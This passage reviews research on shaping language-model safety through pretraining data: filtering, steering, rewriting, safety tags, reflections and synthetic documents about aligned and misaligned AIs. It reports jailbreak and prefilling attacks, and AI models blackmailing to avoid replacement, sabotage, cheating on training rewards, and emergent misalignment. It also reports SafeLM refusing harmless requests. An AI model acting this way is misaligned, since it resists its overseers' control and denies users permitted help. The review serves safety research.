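For example, if three directions in a plane lie along lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is 80 degrees from the nearer one, the closer pair each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has 0.17. A push along the third direction then barely affects the other two concepts, but a push along one of the closer pair moves the other almost as far. If toxicity shares its direction with something useful, suppressing toxicity will damage that too.

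There is a limit to how well any arrangement can do. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / (M(N − 1))).

For the toy experiment, which had 12 features in four dimensions, this gives 0.43.

The toy model was a four-layer network whose activations had four numbers each. Its training data came from three sources, each cycling through the same four symbols by its own rule. Each source contributed four distinct sequences, which gave the 12 features. Li, Chen and colleagues made one source rarer than the others, trained ten models on each mixture and measured the entanglement. It averaged about 0.8 for features of the common sources. For features of the rare source, it was higher when the source was rarest and fell towards 0.8 as the source's share of the data grew.

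By analogy, a model that rarely sees abuse should represent it in a direction shared with other features. But the researchers did not measure this entanglement in Olmo-1B. They trained probes on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model whose training data was 25 per cent 4chan text, and more heads had particularly accurate probes. This fits the theory, but the toxic signal may simply have been stronger.

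#### What steering costs

To detoxify the models, Li, Chen and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along a chosen direction while the model writes. They shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. One of these, ToxiGen, contains statements about 13 demographic groups. Loss is the average per token on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

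| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Comparing the models at the same steering strength makes the 4chan model look better than it should, because the same steering raises its loss more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25. At equal loss, its advantage is less consistent. Near a loss of 2.65, the weakly steered 4chan model is less toxic than any version of the clean model. Near 2.85, it is still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82), but the two models are about level on RealToxicityPrompts.

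Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10 per cent 4chan text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The pattern was similar after ordinary post-training. After direct preference optimisation, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 with no 4chan text, 13.02 with 10 per cent and 15.97 with 20 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, the reduction was much smaller, from 28.00 with no 4chan text to 25.78 with 10 per cent.

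Li, Chen and colleagues also report that, under strong steering, a model whose training data included 4chan text resisted jailbreaks better than one trained on clean data. They used GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. With steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5 per cent of 200 requests for the 4chan model and 46 per cent for the clean model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time on both models.

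These were small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, with two runs per mixture. 4chan also differs from C4 in many ways besides toxicity, such as its short conversational posts, so the best proportion might be different for another source of abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the proportion by experiment. Open-weight models have a more basic limit, because steering happens while the model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out and use a base model that is more toxic than the clean one.

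The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the base model trained without toxic text was the less harmful one. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery studied only the base models, while Li, Chen and colleagues also studied what a developer could do with each model afterwards. A developer has good reason to filter if the base model will be released as it is, but some reason to keep a little toxic text in the data if the model is certain to be post-trained or steered.

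### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering worked much better on biology than on tendencies such as toxicity, presumably because these tendencies do not depend on precise facts. To insult someone, a model needs only ordinary words and a rough idea of what an insult is, which it could get from novels or news reports about harassment. A model may be willing to help with a crime without having trained on any criminal text, since that willingness can be ordinary helpfulness applied to a bad request.

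The biology-filter paper also tested several models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for general harmfulness. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and a few examples of harmful compliance in the prompt could still make them comply.

A model can also learn facts that a filter removed, if it can work them out from the remaining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with an invented pharmacology of 10,000 compounds and 1,500 effects, some of them dangerous. The paper classed saying that a particular drug causes heart failure as acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but classed naming a drug when asked what causes heart failure as harmful, because a poisoner could use the answer.

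They filtered out every harmful statement, pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest, and then trained it to refuse harmful questions. When they supplied the first word of its answer, the model still gave correct harmful answers to 30.6 per cent of the questions. After fine-tuning on harmless data, this rose to 43.2 per cent. The model had evidently learned from the safe examples how to reverse a statement. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.46 to 53.89 per cent.

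Filtering therefore suits knowledge that is precise, rare and hard to derive from the remaining text. A developer can remove a whole subject, such as advanced virology, and accept the loss. Toxicity is not confined to one subject, and in the invented pharmacology the harm came from using facts that patients also need.

### Rewriting harmful passages

Rewriting is meant to keep the information in a harmful passage while changing what the model learns to do with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, around this idea and pretrained it on 600 billion tokens.

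A language model first rated a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the ratings were used to develop classifiers for the rest. A language model and a small network each scored every passage, and the higher score counted. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, which matters less when flagged text is rewritten rather than deleted.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote passages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons, and explained why the subject was sensitive. One original was a web page that offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota and invited readers to comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism.

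The added context may be essential. Trhlik and colleagues also had a larger Llama model rewrite toxic sentences, but told it to preserve the meaning, and bias barely fell. They suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. Another, simpler possibility is that the rewrites kept the stereotypes and only made the language more polite.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite text more selectively. While one model rewrites a passage, a second model trained on hate speech also predicts each next word, and the method lowers the scores of the words that the second model predicts most strongly. It produces several versions and picks one that is low in toxicity and close to the original meaning. After fine-tuning on the rewritten text, GPT2-XL had a toxicity probability of 0.18 instead of 0.42. But the researchers used the same classifier, Detoxify, to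 choose the rewrites and to grade the resulting models, so the classifier's mistakes could have inflated the gain. They also started from models that were already trained, so they did not test whether rewriting prevents toxicity from forming in the first place.

### Refusals and moral lessons

For the worst passages, those rated 4 or 5, Maini and colleagues generated conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes offers an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that the model's refusals would not depend on one format. They also turned the conversations into essays and articles about the ethics of the request, because most pretraining text is not dialogue.

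They measured attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. For base models, they turned the requests into openings for the model to complete. An ordinary base model continued 44 per cent of them harmfully, and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent.

Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. They describe the attack success rates at this point as near zero. Next they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8 per cent, while the rate for the model trained with the full method was 8.4 per cent. They also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would put it at about 10 per cent before the mathematics training, not near zero.

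The table shows how the rate after this mathematical fine-tuning changed as they added each measure. The last row includes the tags described below.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest passages only (rated 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest passages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| … with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| … with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| … with tags on harmful text | 8.4% |

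Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues infer that a model has to be trained on harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The later rows support this better than the second row, where the difference is only five points. Each row's improvement is also hard to attribute to the measure it added, because the measures were cumulative and adding them in a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to help.

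The comparison is good evidence that the safety benefit survives harmless fine-tuning, but not that it survives tampering. When Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, its attack success rate rose above 75 per cent, as did an ordinary model's.

### Tags that decoding avoids

Labelling leaves the harmful text in place and tells the model what it is. In the simplest form, called conditional training, a label c comes before each passage, and training minimises

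L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The model learns to write abuse after one label and civil text after another, so a user who always supplies the civil label should mostly get civil text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak and colleagues, explored this approach earlier with models of about 100 million parameters. According to Maini and colleagues, conditional pretraining gave lower toxicity than fine-tuning did.

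Li, Chen and colleagues compared their own method with two versions of such labelling, one using each post's numerical toxicity score and the other describing the post in words as toxic or non-toxic. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.40 to about 20, but on RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31.15 to 28.32 with one version and 30.09 with the other. A label at the start may influence the model less than the text that follows it.

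Maini and colleagues placed their label inside the passage. They inserted a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points in harmful text, amounting to about 5 per cent of its length, and never in safe text. If the model learns this pattern well, then at any point

p(tag next) ≈ 0.05 × P(passage is harmful | text so far).

The probability of the tag therefore works as a built-in harm detector, much like a probe but available from the model's ordinary output.

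A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this detector to choose what the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and retains the most probable results. Before that last step, SafeBeam calculates how likely the tag would be after each extended text and discards the half with the highest tag probability. Suppose two of four candidates are "mix the powder with" and "heat the powder until", with tag probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, and the other two, beginning "I would not" and "That could hurt", are at 0.002. SafeBeam discards the first two even if they are much more probable as text.

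Tagging helps little unless it starts in pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, the attack success rate after mathematical fine-tuning was about 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when tagging began in pretraining. Like activation steering, SafeBeam protects only those who choose to run it.

### When to start

SafeLM received these measures from the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with SafeLM's, tested later starts. The team trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20 or 60 per cent of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten passages, refusals and tags. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout.

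With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The same pattern held after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the models that started at 0 or 20 per cent did best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent was best at all three stages, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But under the GCG attack, SafeBeam worked better in the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent.

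Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety training more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of safety training, because a model that starts later also sees less of it. They point out that more safety training was not consistently better. That rules out a simple dose effect, but an intermediate amount could still work best. A fair test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only when they appear in training.

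Delaying the measures is not obviously harmful, so a developer who has already begun pretraining can still add them. But even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training, far more than the 100 billion of Olmo 3's midtraining, so the experiment does not show that a short midtraining stage would be enough. Leaving the measures out altogether also reduced general knowledge. The model trained only on safe text scored 6.0 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, against 12.7 per cent for the model that had the measures from the start.

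### Regular safety reflections

SafeLM inserts its tags at random positions, so a tag may come before the harmful sentence it is supposed to mark. Li, Tang and colleagues propose a stricter routine, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide every document into segments of at most about 100 words, ending at a sentence where possible. They use a small classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence, and insert the label directly after the segment. They then add an end-of-document token after each "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to label what it has just written and to stop if the label is "Unsafe".

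They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without these reflections. When prompted with the openings of harmful texts, the model trained without reflections had an attack success rate of 9.89 per cent, and the model trained with them had a rate of 2.92 per cent. The rate was 1.01 per cent for a variant whose reflections also included a short hint about the next segment's content.

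These rates are lower than SafeLM's 11 per cent on the same set of openings, but so is the ordinary model's rate. Maini and colleagues' own ordinary model scored 44 per cent. The two teams used different training data and probably different judges, so only comparisons within each study mean much.

Ordinary post-training removes the base model's improvement. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. The table shows how often the models complied.

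| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in post-training | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.24% |
| Yes | No | 65.45% |
| No | Yes | 17.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.47% |

Pretraining with reflections gave no protection unless the post-training data also contained them. Reflections in post-training gave most of the protection, and including them in pretraining as well more than halved the remaining failures. One reason is that the model with reflections in both stages was better at identifying unsafe replies. It identified 91 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent for the model with reflections only in post-training.

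#### Refusing too much

SafeLM was just as vulnerable to prefilling as the ordinary model, complying 60.91 per cent of the time. Li, Tang and colleagues found that it also refused harmless requests. It declined to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was not culturally appropriate for the trip, and an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

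On 300 everyday requests, 88.66 per cent of SafeLM's replies counted as helpful, compared with 93.67 per cent for the ordinary model and 96 per cent for the model with reflections. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, SafeLM scored 13.12 per cent and the other two scored 27 to 28 per cent. Maini and colleagues had found no such drop in their test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Sam and colleagues found that earlier safety measures slightly reduced refusals under ordinary sampling.

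The examples leave little doubt that the released SafeLM refuses too much, but it is less clear that rewriting its pretraining data caused this. SafeLM had different post-training data from the other two models, and this alone could account for much of the gap on IFEval. Sam and colleagues kept post-training the same, so their comparison is better controlled on this point.

#### Who controls the fine-tuning

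Li, Tang and colleagues designed their method for a company that keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune through its service. The company can add about 30 of its own examples to each customer's data and start every reply with the token that opens a reflection. Under these conditions, the attack success rate was zero after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

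Nobody can make people who download a model take the two precautions, and without them the rates were 20.75 and 79.5 per cent. The variant with hints did no better, as its rate rose from zero to 33.5 per cent after training on mathematics alone. Even well-meaning users can therefore accidentally train regular reflections out of an open-weight base model.

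## Training on documents about how AI should behave

The methods described so far remove, rewrite or label harmful text. A developer can also add text that describes the behaviour they want. Researchers have tried this mainly to reduce a model's tendency to act as a misaligned AI, because they suspect that models learn this tendency from ordinary training text.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model trained on fiction and safety research about misaligned AIs learns to predict that an AI will misbehave, and then misbehaves when a prompt casts it as an AI.

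The hypothesis makes several claims, and an experiment could refute each of them:

- Descriptions of AI shape what a base model does when prompted as an AI. This is wrong if changing only the text about AI leaves the model's choices unchanged.
- The model learns something general about AI. This is wrong if its choices change only in scenarios that the documents describe.
- The effect survives post-training. This is wrong if identical post-training makes the models behave alike.
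- The effect reaches real conversations and tasks, and not just quiz answers about imaginary AIs.

If a model simply imitates the AIs described in its training documents, documents about misaligned AIs should make its behaviour worse and documents about aligned AIs should make it better. If both kinds change its behaviour in the same direction, imitation alone does not explain the effect.

### Four models with different text about AI

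Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet" or "large language model", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents.

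The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data with about 1 per cent synthetic documents added. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents from the 2,671 scenario questions drawn from articles and transcripts. Each document shows an AI in a similar situation choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action, and explains why it rejected the other. The documents are written as research papers, news stories, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. One model was trained on the misaligned set and the other on the aligned set, about 5.5 billion tokens each. No documents were written for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect spreads to questions the documents don't cover.

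Additional models started from the ordinary pretrained model and were trained on the synthetic text only after pretraining. Some were trained on 500 million tokens of it during midtraining. Others were trained on the same amount in a short extra stage after midtraining, mixed in equal parts with repeated midtraining data.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models answered without a system prompt, the standing instruction that usually precedes a conversation.

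| Text about AI in training | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
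| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In the base models, filtering lowered the rate on article questions from 45 to 31 per cent, and aligned documents lowered it to 9 per cent. Misaligned documents throughout training raised it only to 51 per cent and made no difference on the textbook questions, but misaligned documents late in training raised the rate a great deal on both sets. Text about AI can therefore change a base model's choices in either direction.

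The hypothesis's most important claim, that ordinary web text about AI makes models worse, is less certain. The evidence comes from a model trained on filtered data, and the filter was deliberately crude. The researchers put catching all the relevant text ahead of sparing harmless text, so the filter also caught a good deal of writing on science, software, ecology and military matters. A stricter test would remove equally technical text unrelated to AI and check whether the rate of harmful behaviour falls as far.

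The textbook results are encouraging but not a strong test of generality, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same dangers. Tice and colleagues also tried adding material less similar to the questions in midtraining. This was fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and it helped far less on the scenario questions than the targeted documents did. They suggest that most of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or that a model of this size cannot generalise from a story about a kind AI to a decision about copying its own weights.

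### What post-training left

All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on aligned documents throughout shrank from 36 percentage points to 22. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other model.

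Post-training did surprisingly little for the ordinary model, which went from 45 to 41 per cent when its system prompt told it that it was an AI, much as the base models' prompts had. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in their post-training data dealt mostly with toxicity and dangerous requests, not with deception or power-seeking. The documents may have helped partly because they filled that gap, and a developer with better post-training data might gain less from them.

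One result contradicts the simple form of the hypothesis. After post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the ordinary model (27 against 35 per cent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, which is similar to Li, Chen and colleagues' explanation for 4chan text. But the models trained on misaligned documents only late were about ten points worse than the ordinary one. These models had less than a tenth as much misaligned text as the model trained on it throughout, so if this explanation is right, the exposure has to come either early or in large amounts.

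Oddly, this model's misalignment rate had fallen substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up. They had the resources for only one run of each kind, so chance is hard to rule out.

The effect of the aligned documents persisted through some further training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the misalignment rates stayed about the same.

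#### Late documents and lost ability

For the base models, adding the documents late in training worked better than spreading them throughout, and used less than a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, spreading them throughout worked better. Without a system prompt, adding them only during midtraining gave about half as much improvement as spreading them throughout, while adding them in a short stage after midtraining gave about nine-tenths as much. A developer who already has a base model can therefore get much of the benefit without pretraining again.

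The loss of ability was moderate. Averaged over seven tests, the ordinary model scored 49 per cent after post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout 45, and the two late versions 47. Scores on some tests fell further. Using the documents throughout training cut scores on an easy science test from 85 to 74 per cent, and on a test of physical common sense from 66 to 55. Both late versions lost six points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. There was again only one run of each, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation.

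### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether these effects reach a stronger model doing realistic work. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, about 340 million tokens, and another on as many misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. None had safety training, which could have hidden or exaggerated the documents' effect.

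On the scenario questions, the three models ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts. Their scores were much better overall than before, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

In conversation, the models no longer ranked in the same order. Seven tests covered areas including deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone who threatens to replace it. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well on every test as the copy trained without the documents, and much better on those two.

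Tests of the models as agents showed no consistent pattern either, whether they measured secret rule-breaking or cheating on programming problems with no honest solution. The three models' average scores across these tests did not differ significantly.

This is a serious problem for the idea that models simply imitate their training documents. If they did, misaligned documents should have made their conduct worse, but in conversation it stayed the same or improved. OpenAI suggests that the documents' topic may have mattered more than their moral. Both kinds of document make alignment more prominent in the model, and a model that represents alignment failures clearly may need fewer reinforcement learning examples to learn good conduct. The models might also have become better at recognising tests, which would raise their scores without improving their conduct elsewhere.

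Several differences from the earlier experiment could explain the weaker result. This experiment used less synthetic text than any of Tice and colleagues' runs, added it only in midtraining, and mixed nothing else in with it. The model wrote out its reasoning before it answered. The later training rewarded correct solutions and contained no examples of an assistant behaving well, so nothing in it connected the assistant with the AIs in the aligned documents. OpenAI suggests varying the amount, kind and timing of the text, and presents the work as an early negative result.

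### Whether to leave AI out altogether

If text about misaligned AI does harm, a developer might want to remove it all. One objection is that the resulting model would know nothing about the risks. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of AIs in high-stakes situations, whereas the aligned documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and explaining why it declines. The filtered model's answers on personality tests were also closer to chance, which Tice and colleagues interpret as a poor grasp of how an AI should behave.

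Filtering could do damage during later training. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that has never read about this practice may discover it anyway, and would have less basis for recognising it as cheating. It would also be a poor assistant to anyone working on AI safety. Nobody has tested these arguments directly, but they are plausible, and the case for filtering is too weak to outweigh them. When the data already included the aligned documents, filtering lowered the base model's rate only from 9 to 4 per cent and brought no consistent gain after post-training.

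A narrow filter that removes only detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning is easier to defend. Those accounts could help a model work out when somebody is watching. They are precise and fairly rare, like the biology that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out, and a model has little need of them to behave well.

### Teaching the reasons behind the examples

Many developers write a document, called a model specification or constitution, that sets out how their assistant should behave. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. Those conversations may fit several principles, and the model may learn the wrong one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a stage before fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing the specification and the reasons for it.

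Researchers showed that training a model on documents about an assistant's values can change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Their fine-tuning data consisted of conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from favouring affordable things or from favouring American ones. The researchers wrote a specification for each reason, trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each, and fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

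This is good evidence that the text a base model is trained on can determine what later training teaches it. It also suggests that the alignment prior from these documents may work more by determining which of several lessons the model takes from later examples than by setting its conduct directly.

The researchers then used a more serious test, in which the model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on the documents and fine-tuning together cut the misalignment rate from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone on conversations with written-out reasoning left it at 48 and 14 per cent respectively. The test was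 very different from the fine-tuning conversations, which were short and involved no tools.

These figures are less relevant to base models than the cheese experiment, because the Qwen models had already been through their developer's post-training. They show that the two stages work well when one team controls both, but not that the effect of documents in a base model's training would survive another team's post-training. The benefit also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. With 41 million tokens of documents, Li, Wichers and colleagues needed 40 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations without written-out reasoning to match fine-tuning alone. With many conversations that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B, and both methods came close to zero.

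Including reasons in the specification also helped. When trained on rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted them to justify a harmful act in 20 per cent of cases. Explaining the values behind each rule cut this to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, cut it to 12 per cent.

#### Claude

Anthropic has used similar documents in its own products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail that Claude 4 models committed in tests to pretraining. The safety training for those models was almost entirely chat without tools. The researchers argue that in an unfamiliar scenario with tools and emails, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one sabotage test when the prompt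 gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Anthropic trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat data. Training on a large, well-built set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described an AI staying calm in difficult conversations. Fiction worked here, though it had little effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's models were much stronger, and its stories explained the character's reasons and feelings, but nobody has tested which difference matters.

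The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's rewarded mathematics and code. Documents seem to add to the effect of safety training, which is a weaker property than having an effect that lasts through training for something else. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

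Training on chat can be more efficient than training on documents. In the same work, training on 3 million tokens of chat in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas cut the average misalignment rate on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

#### Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of good traits, generated Reddit threads, emails and papers about a Gemini with those traits, and then added chat examples. The chat examples improved results on all four safety tests, which included a therapy conversation with a deluded client and agent tasks with strong incentives to break rules. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chat examples.

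Getting even that far took many weeks. Early versions badly damaged the model's abilities, and models learned to list the traits before they reliably showed them. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seemed to work better than starting from a post-trained one, perhaps because there were no chat skills for the documents to overwrite. If too many documents show a trait in exactly the situation that calls for it, the model may learn to display the trait everywhere. The team made a related mistake with chat data, which taught a model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

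### From the first token or at the end

Most of this work adds the documents late in training, partly because that costs less. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that this is too late for some purposes. They inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only beside harmful material.

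One 3-billion-parameter model was trained with the reflections throughout, and another with the same reflections only at the end. The comparison is unusually careful because both models learned from exactly the same tokens overall and had the same post-training. The model with early reflections followed the constitution better and made more aligned choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. The late model did no better on those dilemmas than a model with no reflections at all. The early model led the late one by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

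For resistance to jailbreaks, however, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches.

Tice and colleagues found that documents introduced late in training worked nearly as well as those introduced early, but their documents described situations close to the test questions. The two results may mean that midtraining can teach a model what to do in the situations it describes, while broader values need more time to form. This would also fit OpenAI's finding that the effect faded as the tests became less similar to the documents. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the studies used different kinds of text and models.

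The early reflections lost much of their benefit when the fine-tuning conversations did not match the character in the reflections. This is a weakness for an open-weight base model because other people will fine-tune it.

### Confining bad behaviour to a special token

Training on aligned documents does not protect a model from bad fine-tuning data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Such narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four models became misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After the financial training, the model trained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

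Some of the same researchers, at the non-profit Geodesic Research, then tried to limit how far the damage spreads. They started from inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method. The developer adds an instruction to each bad example telling the model to give harmful advice, then leaves the instruction out when deploying the model. Because the instruction already makes the bad answer likely, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without it.

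In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a new token that stands for a quarantine mode. The token has no meaning until the developer gives it one, and the developer can stop the model from ever writing it. They trained a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave in this mode but behave well otherwise, and on an equal amount of repeated pretraining text. After some ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

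The model trained on the documents gave risky advice on 21 per cent of new questions, compared with 49 per cent for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. Harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean English, still carried over to normal use, as intended. But ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the advice questions and about as well on the broader tests, without any midtraining.

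The new method performed best in reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded dangerous advice, an unprotected model became misaligned almost everywhere. Models trained on a mix of documents covering all three kinds of misconduct showed close to zero misalignment outside quarantine mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Inoculation prompting did better when the training also rewarded following formatting instructions.

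Prompts without the special quarantine token also made the fine-tuned model give more risky advice. Telling it in plain English that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate from 21 to 51 per cent, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43 per cent. The same prompts had no such effect before the fine-tuning on bad advice, so the fine-tuning had linked the risky advice to a loose group of related prompts as well as to the token.

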